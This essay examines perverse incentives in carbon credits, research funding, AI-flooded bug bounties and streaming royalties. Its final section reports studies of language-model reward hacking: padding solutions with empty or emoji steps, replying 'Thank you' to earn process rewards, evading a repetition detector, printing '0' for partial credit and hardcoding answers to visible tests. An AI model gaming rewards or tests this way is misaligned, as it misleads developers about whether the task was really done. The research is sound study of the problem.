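The Russian evidence is even harder to explain without the credits. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied factories in Joint Implementation, a similar Kyoto scheme for industrialised countries. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that they found dramatic rises in waste gases at two Russian plants between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013. The gases were HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that the plants' output of their main product did not rise to match. So demand for the product cannot account for the extra waste.

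Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, mentions the same researchers' much larger estimate that Joint Implementation may have raised emissions by 600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That figure covers the whole scheme, not just these plants.

### Did the credits do more harm than good?

Munnings and colleagues accept that CDM factories responded to the perverse incentive, but argue that the rules also left many real reductions uncredited, because each factory's ceiling stayed fixed while the market for refrigerant grew. Suppose a factory would have released 800 tonnes of HFC-23 a year without the scheme, but its ceiling is 600 tonnes. If it destroys all 800 tonnes, it receives no credit for 200 of them. Suppose a second factory would have released only 400 tonnes, but has raised its ceiling to 600. It receives credits for destroying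 200 tonnes that it would not otherwise have produced. The two errors cancel out, so the factories' combined credits match their combined real reductions of 1,200 tonnes.

They applied this reasoning to 12 projects, 11 in China and one in Mexico, that accounted for about 84 per cent of the HFC-23 in the scheme. They concluded that the unpaid reductions probably offset nearly all of the undeserved credits.

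That conclusion depends on how much HFC-23 the factories would have released without the scheme, which nobody observed. Munnings and colleagues use projections for all developing countries that range from 3,400 to 17,800 tonnes in 2013. The low projection applies if factories would have gradually installed the equipment anyway, but Munnings and colleagues know of none in a developing country that did so without credits. They assume that factories burned virtually all their HFC-23 while earning credits.

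Even if they are right, their result doesn't contradict Schneider's, because the payments could have led some factories to make more waste while the scheme as a whole did no net damage. But the scheme was still an expensive way to deal with the gas, since it produced hundreds of millions of credits and left total emissions roughly unchanged.

### A tax, a lower ceiling and a ban

In 2005 China became the first to reduce the incentive, by taxing the revenue from these credits at 65 per cent. At a price of €10, a factory still kept €3.50 per credit, more than three times the cost of destruction. If destruction cost a full €1, the tax would have removed the profit only at prices below about €2.86. Every eligible factory joined the scheme despite the tax.

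In 2010 the CDM's board suspended the crediting rules. Carbon Market Watch (2011) reports that this followed a formal request from campaigners and an investigation that confirmed major loopholes. The sixth version of the rules then lowered the maximum creditable rate of waste from 3 to 1 per cent. The table shows the effect on a factory that makes 20,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and previously recorded a waste rate of at least 3 per cent.

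| Waste rate | HFC-23 destroyed | Credits with a 3% limit | Credits with a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 300 tonnes | 3.5 million | 2.3 million |
| 2% | 400 tonnes | 4.7 million | 2.3 million |
| 3% | 600 tonnes | 7.0 million | 2.3 million |
| 4% | 800 tonnes | 7.0 million | 2.3 million |

The factory can double its credits under the 3 per cent limit by letting waste rise from 1.5 to 3 per cent. It gains nothing from extra waste under the 1 per cent limit, because even the cleanest factory that Munnings and colleagues mention produced 1.37 per cent. A limit works best when it is below the lowest level the earner can achieve. The 1 per cent limit did not remove the incentive to make more refrigerant, because each extra tonne still earned 117 credits. The ceiling on output was therefore still necessary.

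The European Union went further and barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013. New Zealand had introduced a similar ban in December 2012. These bans ended the perverse incentive for sellers to those markets, but they also took away the factories' reason to destroy the gas. Öko-Institut's *Options for continuing GHG abatement from CDM and JI industrial gas projects* (2014) warned that weak demand for credits after 2012 put the projects at risk of shutting down. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that factories leaving the scheme would release the equivalent of 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

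Stanley and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, estimated from air measurements that global emissions of HFC-23 reached a record high in 2018. By then China and India had announced other programmes to destroy the gas, so the bans alone can't explain the record.

Reimbursing the factories only for the cost of destroying the gas was a cheaper option from the start, and would have given them no profit on an extra tonne of waste. In an April 2010 article, EIA put the direct cost in developing countries at $60 million a year for the equivalent of 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 20 cents a tonne. Governments eventually required destruction by law in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

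### Paying universities by the paper

A government that funds universities by the number of papers they publish gives researchers a reason to split one study into two papers, or to publish work they would otherwise have abandoned. Australia's government began using publication counts this way in the 1990s. Its formula gave more credit for a book than for an article, but an article in an obscure journal counted as much as one in a leading journal.

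Linda Butler (2003) argued in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* that Australia had produced more papers of lower quality. Its share of the papers in a large citation database had risen by 25 per cent in a decade. Yet the country had dropped from sixth in 1988 to tenth by 1993 in a ranking of 11 countries by how often other researchers cited their papers. In a companion paper, she found that the number of articles had grown fastest in journals with low citation rates. She blamed funding based on publication counts, both from the government and within universities.

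Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) disagreed with Butler in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* They repeated her analysis with data covering a longer period and found that Australia's share of papers and their citation impact both increased after the reforms. Even when they reconstructed Butler's data, they had difficulty finding the decline she described. Butler replied that they had misunderstood the Australian context.

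Much of the dispute is about when the policy began. Publication counts did not affect the government's grants until the mid-1990s, after the fall in the rankings that Butler reported. The grant formula can explain that fall only if universities were already responding to internal schemes or preparing for the new rules. Analysts who choose an early starting date will attribute some bad years to the policy, while those who choose a later one will see mainly the recovery.

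It also matters whether one measures average or total citations. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers with an average of 10 citations each, then adds 25 papers with 4 citations each. The average falls to 8.8, but total citations rise from 1,000 to 1,100. A country could therefore publish more papers in weak journals and still contribute more to science. Van den Besselaar and colleagues claim that quality improved as well, but they cannot show that the formula was responsible, because nobody knows how Australian research would have developed without it.

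Butler's evidence fits padding better than splitting, since neither side tracked how many papers each study produced. Even if she is right, the case is milder than that of the refrigerant factories. The government wanted more research and may have got some of it in a poor form, but it was not trying to reduce the number of weak papers.

Australia removed publication counts from its main research grants in 2017. Norway had meanwhile adopted a tiered schedule, in which an article in a selected group of leading journals earns three times as much as one elsewhere. A Norwegian university would gain from splitting a paper good enough for those journals only if the researcher could turn it into at least four ordinary papers. Aagaard, Bloch and Schneider (2015), in *Impacts of performance-based research funding systems*, found that Norway's output rose while its citation impact stayed about the same.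 This is what one would hope for from a tiered schedule, but Australia did at least as well without one if van den Besselaar and colleagues are right.

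## Field evidence from bug bounties and creator payments since generative AI

Most bug bounties were tiered, like Norway's payments for papers, well before AI models could write a convincing security report. A company pays most for the flaws that would do the most damage, less for minor ones, and nothing for a report it rejects. But somebody has to read every report before the company can decide what to pay, and the schedule doesn't account for the time that takes.

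### curl's bounty before the flood

curl is a free program for moving data across the internet, with perhaps 30 billion copies in phones, cars and games consoles. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published detailed figures on its bounty. The project began paying in April 2019 through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others. The table shows what came of the first 477 reports, according to Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*, written about five and a half years later.

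| Outcome | Reports | Share | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed security flaw | 73 | 15% | About $500 for low severity, $2,500 for medium, almost $5,000 for high |
| Ordinary bug | 92 | 19% | Nothing |
| Neither | 311 | 65% | Nothing |
| Still under review | 1 | – | – |

The bounty paid $84,260 for 69 of these flaws, about $1,220 per paid flaw but only $177 per report received. One researcher, Harry Sintonen, found 25 of the 69.

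So two thirds of the reports were worthless even then. Some senders ran an automatic scanner over the code or the website and submitted whatever it printed. Bad reports did little harm because they were usually obvious and the team could dismiss them within minutes. HackerOne also lowered the sender's reputation score.

The arrangement gave the curl project a slight incentive to have flaws. For some years a sponsored fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards and gave the project 20 per cent of its money for each flaw. Even if the fund had covered every reward, the project's share would have come to about $21,000 in five and a half years. That is probably too little to lead anyone to plant flaws, and the team was not generous in approving reports.

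### Worthless reports that look good

On 28 December 2023, someone reported that curl could write more data into a block of memory than the block could hold. The report was in proper English and included a proposed fix. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, read the code three times in 19 minutes, found no such problem, and asked where it was. The reporter sent confused replies, which Stenberg suspects came from a language model, and he closed the report that afternoon. He could have dismissed a report copied from an automated scanner in a few minutes.

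Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that by early July 2025, only about 5 per cent of that year's security reports to curl had turned out to be real flaws. Each report took three or four members of a seven-person team between half an hour and three hours apiece, or at least an hour and a half of combined time. At that minimum, the team spends about 10 hours for every flaw it confirms if 15 per cent of reports are real, and 30 hours if 5 per cent are. Some members may have only three hours a week for curl.

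Stenberg estimated that about 20 per cent of the reports were "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-generated text. Slop alone can't explain the fall in the confirmed share, since adding that much to the earlier reports would only have lowered the share from 15 to about 12 per cent. He suspects that AI also misled many of the people whose reports looked human, and wonders whether earlier researchers had already found the easy flaws.

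His running totals support the first explanation. The total number of confirmed flaws rose from 73 to 87 in roughly the last 15 months of the bounty, or just under one a month, compared with 1.1 a month before. Good reports became only slightly rarer, so the confirmed share fell mainly because of a large increase in bad reports, which is a form of padding.

The reputation penalty did not deter newcomers, who could open another account the following week. Stenberg thought many of the senders believed they were helping, and he warned that removing the money might not stop them.

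### What happened when curl stopped paying

In January 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, Stenberg said that some described real bugs but none was a security flaw. Later that month, he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that payment would stop on 31 January. By then, the bounty had paid out more than $100,000.

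Stenberg had considered charging a fee to submit a report, perhaps refunding it if the report was sound. In theory, a small deposit can deter AI-generated reports at little cost to careful researchers. But he expected international payments and disputed charges to create more work for the team, and he feared that a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

He blamed the money for much of the flood. According to HackerOne's figures, though, the number of reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly over the same year. Payment may have attracted the bad reports, but something else must explain why so many went to curl.

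Stenberg's later posts allow a comparison of the periods before and after payment ended. The monthly figures below are calculated from the totals and rates he gives.

| Period | Payment | Where people sent reports | What arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | About 7 reports a month, 15% confirmed |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About 18 a month, under 5% confirmed |
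| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Far fewer reports, including some slop |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About 36 a month, 15–16% confirmed |

What happened in February doesn't by itself prove that the money had caused the problem. In *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, a weekly email to subscribers, Stenberg pointed out that curl had also moved its reports to GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and that some senders might not have found the new address yet.

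The team disliked GitHub's system and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes reports then arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which would be unexpected if the flood had depended on money. Most were now good, and even those that did not reveal a security flaw were more likely than before to identify a real bug.

The obvious explanation is that the AI tools had improved. Almost every report now showed signs of AI, including the correct ones. When a reader asked what curl had done to raise the quality, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him that they had noticed the same trend. The poll was informal, but curl's decision about its own bounty is unlikely to explain better reports at so many other projects.

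Ending payment may still have helped by discouraging rubbish reports sent in the hope of a reward. Stenberg's figures can't separate that effect from the effect of better tools, because they don't show what would have happened if curl had kept paying. They do show that a project can receive more good reports than ever without offering a bounty, and that a ban on AI-written reports, which might have seemed sensible in 2025, would have excluded nearly all the good ones a year later.

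### Too many good reports

Curl's team soon found that it could not keep up with good reports either. By mid-April, *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* put the rate at one report every 20 hours. If each takes the team at least an hour and a half, that is a minimum of about 55 hours a month. Good reports usually take longer, because a real flaw also needs a fix, a test and a public notice. Stenberg soon spent almost all his days on the backlog, and his wife told him she was worried about his hours.

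In July, curl stopped accepting any security reports so that its maintainers could rest. Stenberg later called this possibly their best decision in a long while. Nobody had yet found any harm from it, though he admitted that it was too early to know. From 26 October, curl required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where others could help assess them, but this lets attackers read about a flaw before users have a fixed version.

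Reports from better tools still need checking. In May, someone with access to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scanned curl's code and sent the team five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours' work, the team agreed with one. Stenberg also reports that scans with other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Those fixes should have made it harder for outsiders to find more flaws, so the rise in confirmed flaws is more impressive.

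Researchers who receive no money can still earn credit. A confirmed flaw gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws, and researchers can boast of finding one in software as widely used as curl. A CVE number is close to a quality-blind reward, since trivial flaws get one as well as dangerous ones. Stenberg complains that researchers now use AI to find combinations of settings that no real user would choose, and treat every oddity as a vulnerability. He would like to ignore the least serious flaws, but if curl refuses a number to a genuine flaw, the reporter can appeal and another body may assign one.

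One such appeal, over a bug that curl had already fixed, lasted from February to June 2026. The organisation that hears appeals asked the project three times to explain its position before agreeing that the bug should not get a number. The researcher had reported the bug in December, when curl still paid for reports of flaws, so the initial motive may have been money as well as credit.

### Google asks for proof, then stops paying

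Google's experience was less encouraging. Since 2022 it had paid outsiders to find flaws in its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. In March 2026 it began demanding stronger proof for certain tiers of the programme. Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* quotes two examples of such proof: a fix the project had already accepted, or a demonstration in OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests software by feeding it unexpected inputs. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) presented this as a refusal to accept AI-generated reports, but the statement it quotes is only about the low quality of some of them.

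On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in these products. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The pause did not affect reports already under review. Google continued to accept reports of problems in its software supply chain, such as ways for an attacker to tamper with the code before users receive it. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

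The demand for proof had clearly not solved the problem after six months. One possible reason is that Google required proof only for certain tiers, and its notice does not identify the tiers that received the bad reports. Another is that senders lose nothing by ignoring the rule, while someone at Google still has to open the report to find that the proof is missing or fake.

This evidence does not show that paid programmes attract worse reports than unpaid ones like curl. About 84 per cent of the curl reports that Stenberg praised were not security flaws, so Google might call most of them invalid, and Stenberg might find some of Google's reports useful. Without Google's figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much the two sets of reports differ.

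Google suggested that researchers try its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to open-source code. Unlike a written report, a proposed code change can be tested by a computer before a person reviews it. Curl runs about 200 sets of automatic checks on each proposed change, and Stenberg says that nobody needs to spend time on it until it passes. As a result, bad code had not become as much of a problem as bad reports.

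Tests can still miss poor work. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* describes a study in which researchers at the security company 1Password found that 49 per cent of AI-written fixes left at least one way to exploit the flaw. A programme that paid for any fix that passed the tests could therefore often pay for AI-written fixes that don't solve the problem.

### Higher rewards and a different kind of pause

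Google also revised its bounties for Android and the Chrome browser. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) says the aim was to reward quality and real-world impact over volume. The higher reward gives skilled researchers more reason to look for serious flaws, but it doesn't discourage padding. If a generated report costs 10 cents, a $1.5 million prize makes it worth sending even with a one-in-10-million chance of success. Google therefore has to demand evidence so hard to fake that a careless report has practically no chance.

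The Internet Bug Bounty, which had once funded curl's rewards, stopped accepting new submissions around the end of March 2026. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80 per cent going to people who found new flaws and 20 per cent to support fixing them, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026).

HackerOne, which runs the fund, said that AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It did not blame junk reports, and grading reports more strictly would not solve the problem, because the reports are correct. If flaws have become easier to find but not to fix, the 80–20 split pays too much for finding them. Meanwhile, Node.js, a widely used system for running websites, lost the money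 for its rewards and kept accepting reports without paying for them.

Paying for the first correct report does not prevent duplicates either. In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. Each sender might have done good work, but reports after the first were of little use.

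### Rules that make reporting harder

Other programmes kept their bounties and made it harder to take part. Oyama and colleagues list rules including those below. The last column is an assessment of which honest researchers each rule is most likely to hurt.

| Programme | Rule | Honest researchers most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Immunefi | One report every 24 hours for newly registered researchers until one earns a payment | Newcomers with several findings |
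| Cantina | A deposit for each report, which it refunds for rejected reports made in good faith | People short of cash |
| Code4rena | Stricter limits for researchers with a poor record of valid reports | People whose early reports reviewers wrongly rejected |
| GitHub, for its own software | A working demonstration of every flaw | People who can't safely demonstrate a flaw |
| Node.js | No reports from newcomers without a track record on HackerOne | All newcomers to HackerOne |

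Requiring a demonstration of harm can exclude serious findings. The security company GitGuardian reported private keys that had leaked onto the internet. Reviewers closed those reports without paying because they wanted proof that the keys could do damage, which would have required GitGuardian to carry out an attack.

In the model by Oyama and colleagues, rules like these drive away skilled researchers but not attackers. The company first posts a bounty. Researchers then keep joining as long as their expected earnings, minus the effort of searching, cover the cost of complying with the rules. Finally, the researchers and a fixed number of attackers decide how hard to search.

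In the main example, stricter rules raise the company's total costs by 9 per cent if reviewing is free. The published figures imply that the company breaks even if reviewing made up about 13 per cent of its total costs before the change, and saves money if the share was higher.

This assumes that the company leaves its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a company that always sets the best bounty never gains from stricter rules, because it can get fewer reports by offering less money. The model leaves out generated reports, and lowering the bounty would backfire in a programme full of them.

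In the model, when most researchers leave a platform, those who remain face less competition, and each one's chance of being the first to find a serious flaw rises by about a third. Average earnings per active researcher also rise, which the platform might take as a sign that its rules are working, even though the researchers as a group now find fewer flaws.

A company can use its own records to check roughly whether a new rule was worthwhile. It compares the savings on reviews and bounties with the number of valid serious reports it lost, multiplied by the cost of a break-in. Suppose the rule saves $300,000 a year, the company receives four fewer serious reports, and a break-in costs $50,000. Even if attackers found all four missing flaws, the damage would be $200,000, so the rule was worthwhile. If a break-in costs $1 million, the check is inconclusive, because a single break-in would exceed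 the savings but attackers might have found none of the flaws.

Attackers may well find few of the flaws that researchers would have found, at least in the short term. Oyama and colleagues cite research by RAND, an American research institute, on how often different people independently discover the same flaw. The rate was under 1 per cent within 90 days, rising to about 40 per cent over 14 years. If attackers and researchers mostly find different flaws, losing some researchers does less damage than the model predicts.

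The predicted loss of good reports did not appear when curl removed its bounty, but better AI tools arrived at almost the same time and probably hid any loss. Attackers can use the same tools, so a larger number of confirmed flaws does not prove that curl's users are safer.

### Paying musicians by the play

Music streaming services have a similar problem because they pay per play, and software can produce both the music and the plays. Spotify counts a play once someone has listened to a track for 30 seconds, whatever the track's length. If someone uploads ten minutes of recorded rain, a listener who hears it all generates one payment if it is a single track, but 20 if it is split into 30-second tracks.

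In November 2023 Spotify announced that recordings of noise, such as rain or static, would have to last at least two minutes to earn royalties. An uploader can still split a long recording into two-minute tracks, so the rule reduces the profit from splitting without removing it. Paying by the minute would remove that profit. The rule also excludes anyone with an honest reason to make a shorter recording, although few listeners probably want noise recordings that short.

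Spotify also announced that a track would need at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months to earn anything. It said tracks below that level had been earning an average of 3 cents a month. The threshold therefore costs an amateur musician with 900 genuine plays very little, but someone with thousands of barely played tracks could lose a substantial income.

A fraudster can get round this threshold more easily than an amateur can reach it. Suppose he has 10,000 generated tracks and uses software to play each one 500 times. None qualifies, but if he concentrates the same 5 million plays on 5,000 of the tracks, each of those reaches 1,000 and qualifies. Spotify tried to prevent this by also requiring an undisclosed minimum number of different listeners. It also said it would charge record labels and distributors for each track on which it found flagrant fake plays. Like a deposit in a bug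 bounty, this charge makes failed attempts cost money.

Deezer, a French streaming service, estimated in 2025 that fully AI-generated tracks made up 18 per cent of new uploads but only about 0.5 per cent of plays, and that up to 70 per cent of those plays were fraudulent. If these estimates are right, hardly anyone was listening to most of this music, and much of it existed to collect royalties on fake plays. A threshold based on revenue, like the one in Chaimanowong's model, would reward such tracks along with popular ones unless the service removed the fake plays first.

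Deezer said it excluded fraudulent plays from royalties and kept fully AI-generated tracks out of its automatic recommendations. If the detection is accurate, the first rule affects only tracks with fake plays. The second also affects musicians who generate songs honestly and have real listeners, because Deezer will not automatically recommend their work to anyone new.

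## Training experiments: paying a model for steps and partial answers

In 1998 the Danish researchers Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal. An untrained rider falls over long before reaching the goal, so a reward there alone would have taught it very little. The researchers also rewarded it for moving towards the goal, but in their first experiments they didn't penalize it for moving away. The rider learned to circle near the start because it was rewarded again on every lap.

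A language model that fails a hard problem on every attempt similarly learns nothing from a reward for the right answer. Developers can add process rewards, which score the intermediate steps, or partial credit, which rewards an answer that meets some of the requirements. But if the extra reward is easier to collect than the main one, the model may learn to collect it instead of solving the problem, as in the bicycle experiment.

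### Rewarding progress without rewarding laps

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which measures how promising it is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If γ is 1, the extra reward is the change in potential.

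Suppose the bicycle circles through three places, A, B and C, which are 30, 20 and 10 metres from the goal. Let the potential of each place be minus its distance.

| Move | Distance to the goal | Reward for approaching only | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 30 m to 20 m | 10 | 10 |
| B to C | 20 m to 10 m | 10 | 10 |
| C to A | 10 m to 30 m | 0 | −20 |
| Full lap | – | 20 | 0 |

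Riding straight from A to the goal earns 30 points for approaching it, which is less than two laps earn. Enough laps will earn more than any prize for reaching the goal. Under the potential rule, the rider loses as many points moving away from the goal as it gained moving toward it.

The same cancellation works when γ is below 1. The first move earns γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted by one step, earns γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which removes the γΦ(s₁) from the first. After T moves, all that remains is

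γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless run the first term shrinks to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). All policies start in the same state, so they all receive the same extra reward and the best policy stays the same. If runs can end, the designer must give every final state a potential of zero, because otherwise a policy could gain by choosing where to finish.

With γ at 0.9, a rider who stands still at A earns 0.9 × (−30) + 30 = 3 points on every step, which add up to 30 when discounted over an endless run. A rider who goes from A through B and C to the goal earns 12, 11 and 10 points, which discounting reduces to 12, 9.9 and 8.1, also a total of 30. The points therefore don't favour standing still, and the two riders' totals differ only by the prize at the goal.

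Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment. But their guarantee doesn't cover how quickly training finds the best policy.

### When every extra step pays

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a language model with the same problem as the bicycle. They trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family to solve maths problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points. A second model, called a process reward model, scored each step of the solution between 0 and 1, and the model being trained also received the sum of these scores.

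A solution could therefore score higher by having more steps, whether or not they helped. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", followed by a long run of steps containing a single word or an emoji. The process reward model gave the opening steps more than 0.9 each and some of the later ones as little as 0.12. Even at 0.12 each, 42 empty steps score more than a right answer. The whole response scored about 146 points.

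On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, the model's accuracy fell from 24.9 per cent before training to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training problems. A model rewarded only for right answers reached 30.6 per cent.

The way Gao and colleagues trained the process reward model may have contributed. They labelled a step correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. An empty step can easily pass that test, because it leaves the problem as solvable as before.

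One obvious fix is to subtract a fixed penalty for each step, much as charging a dollar per item could discourage diggers from splitting fossils. Gao and colleagues took a correct solution, padded it with empty or repeated steps, and compared the rewards. The padded version could still earn more, even with the penalty. A penalty that works for every step is hard to find. Subtracting 0.10 still leaves a reward of 0.02 for an empty step that scores 0.12, while a penalty large enough to deter a vague step that scores 0.98 would make the reward for nearly every genuine step negative.

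### Differences that cancel out

Gao and colleagues' Delta method prevents the number of steps from affecting the total step reward. Each step before the last two receives its score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step receives its full score, and the last receives nothing because the reward for a right answer already covers it.

If the first four steps of a five-step solution score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.7 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. The later scores cancel out, so the model gains nothing by inserting a hundred more steps in the middle.

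This resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee. The bicycle always starts from the same place, whereas a language model chooses its own first step and can gain points by choosing one that scores well. It can gain at most 1 point this way, though, and a right answer earns 5.

A second repair, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and then replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.7, a step that scores 0.9 earns nothing and a step that scores 0.2 loses 0.5. Padding a solution with plausible steps therefore no longer raises the total reward, and obviously empty steps lower it.

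Gao and colleagues also tried rescaling the process rewards to a standard range, as some developers do. This only postponed the damage. Accuracy was 29.7 per cent after two passes through the training problems but fell to 12.4 per cent after five.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame the practice of adding up step scores. They point out that developers who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions usually rank each one by its lowest-scoring step, but in training they add the scores.

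The table follows one of their examples, a nine-step attempt that ended in a wrong answer. The model planned its approach in the first three steps and tried to carry it out in the other six. Their process reward model can give negative scores. The third column adds up the scores from each step to the end, which is the credit that training normally gives that step before comparing it with other attempts.

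| Step | Score | Credit when scores are summed | Credit from the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
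| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

With summed scores, training on the failed attempt still makes the planning steps more likely, while making the solving steps less likely. Over many problems, this produced a model that planned its solutions but never carried them out.

Under the worst-step rule, the lowest score in the solution becomes the credit for that step and every step before it, and later steps get zero. In this example, no step gains anything from the failed attempt. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smoothed version in which every step has some weight and the lowest-scoring step has the most.

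The next table shows the results of both studies. The studies used different models and tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Reward used in training | Gao and colleagues: accuracy on MATH | Cheng and colleagues: average of five maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% | 48.3% |
| Summed process rewards | 11.2% | About 30% |
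| Delta, with right answers | 30.7% | – |
| Delta and Clip, with right answers | 31.4% | – |
| Worst step, no answers | – | 49.3% |
| Worst step, with answers to a tenth of the problems | – | 53.3% |

Summing the process rewards did serious harm in both studies, and both repairs removed that harm. It is less clear whether the repaired process rewards add much. Delta's lead over rewarding right answers alone was 5 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test. Delta and Clip together beat rewarding right answers alone on five of six models, by less than a percentage point each, and did slightly worse on the sixth.

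The worst-step rule matched the accuracy of training that rewards right answers, in about 30 per cent of the training steps. The policy's rewards did not depend on whether its answers were right, so developers could use the rule for problems whose answers nobody has worked out.

The 53.3 per cent average depends heavily on one test of 40 problems, on which the model trained with the combined reward scored 82.5 per cent and the model rewarded only for right answers scored 60. Without that test, their averages are about 46 and 45 per cent. But with two other starting models, the combined reward still led by 3 to 4 points without that test.

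### "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday"

The worst-step rule delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In every run where Cheng and colleagues trained on process rewards alone, the model eventually stopped solving problems. In their main example, process rewards rose and the share of right answers collapsed after about 270 training steps. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing.

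They explain that the process reward model reads from left to right, so it scores a harmless remark highly because it can't tell that no solution will follow. The rule may also have contributed to the collapse, since an extra step can never raise the lowest score and may reduce it, which gives a policy a reason to write less. Adding right answers for a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse, because a reply such as "Thank you" never matches the answer to a maths problem.

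An earlier version of their method had led the model to merge its steps. Training compares each attempt with others at the same problem, and this version subtracted the others' average step score from the score of each step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two solutions each score 0.6 in total. A solution with three steps ends up with 0.3, while one with a single step ends up with 0.5. The model learned to write its whole solution as one step, which left the process reward model with no intermediate steps to check.

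In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards, and the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that still contained the right answer. The program that checked answers marked these responses correct, and training collapsed within five steps. When the researchers withheld the reward from responses that a repetition detector caught, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

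### Partial credit for programs that run

A computer can check a program by running it on test inputs, so developers often reward a model only if its program passes every test. In *Agnostics*, a study of training models to use less common programming languages, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) tried giving partial credit. A program earned 1 point if it passed every test, 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong output, and nothing if it crashed.

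The model learned to get the 0.2 reward. It often labelled its answer a "draft", then wrote a program that printed a fixed string such as "0" instead of attempting the problem.

Printing "0" can earn more than an honest attempt at a hard problem. Suppose an honest attempt is right 5 per cent of the time, runs but gives a wrong output 55 per cent of the time, and crashes the other 40 per cent. It earns an average of 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.16 points. A program that prints "0" never crashes, so it earns 0.20. With the same crash rate, honest attempts earn more only if they are right more than 10 per cent of the time. The partial credit therefore does most harm on the hard problems where it was meant to help.

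| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems solved | Held-out Codeforces problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

Both tests consist of competitive programming problems, and the model wrote its solutions in the programming language Lua. The Codeforces column is the stronger evidence, because the second partial-credit run's LiveCodeBench score was within the ordinary range. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report two other runs with the same main settings, for which they don't mention partial credit, and these scored 19.9 and 21.6 per cent on LiveCodeBench. Even the partial-credit models did better than the untrained one, which solved 11 per cent. The experiment covers one small model in one language.

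The researchers also tried rewarding programs that passed only the tests printed in the problem. The model then wrote the answers to those tests directly into its programs.

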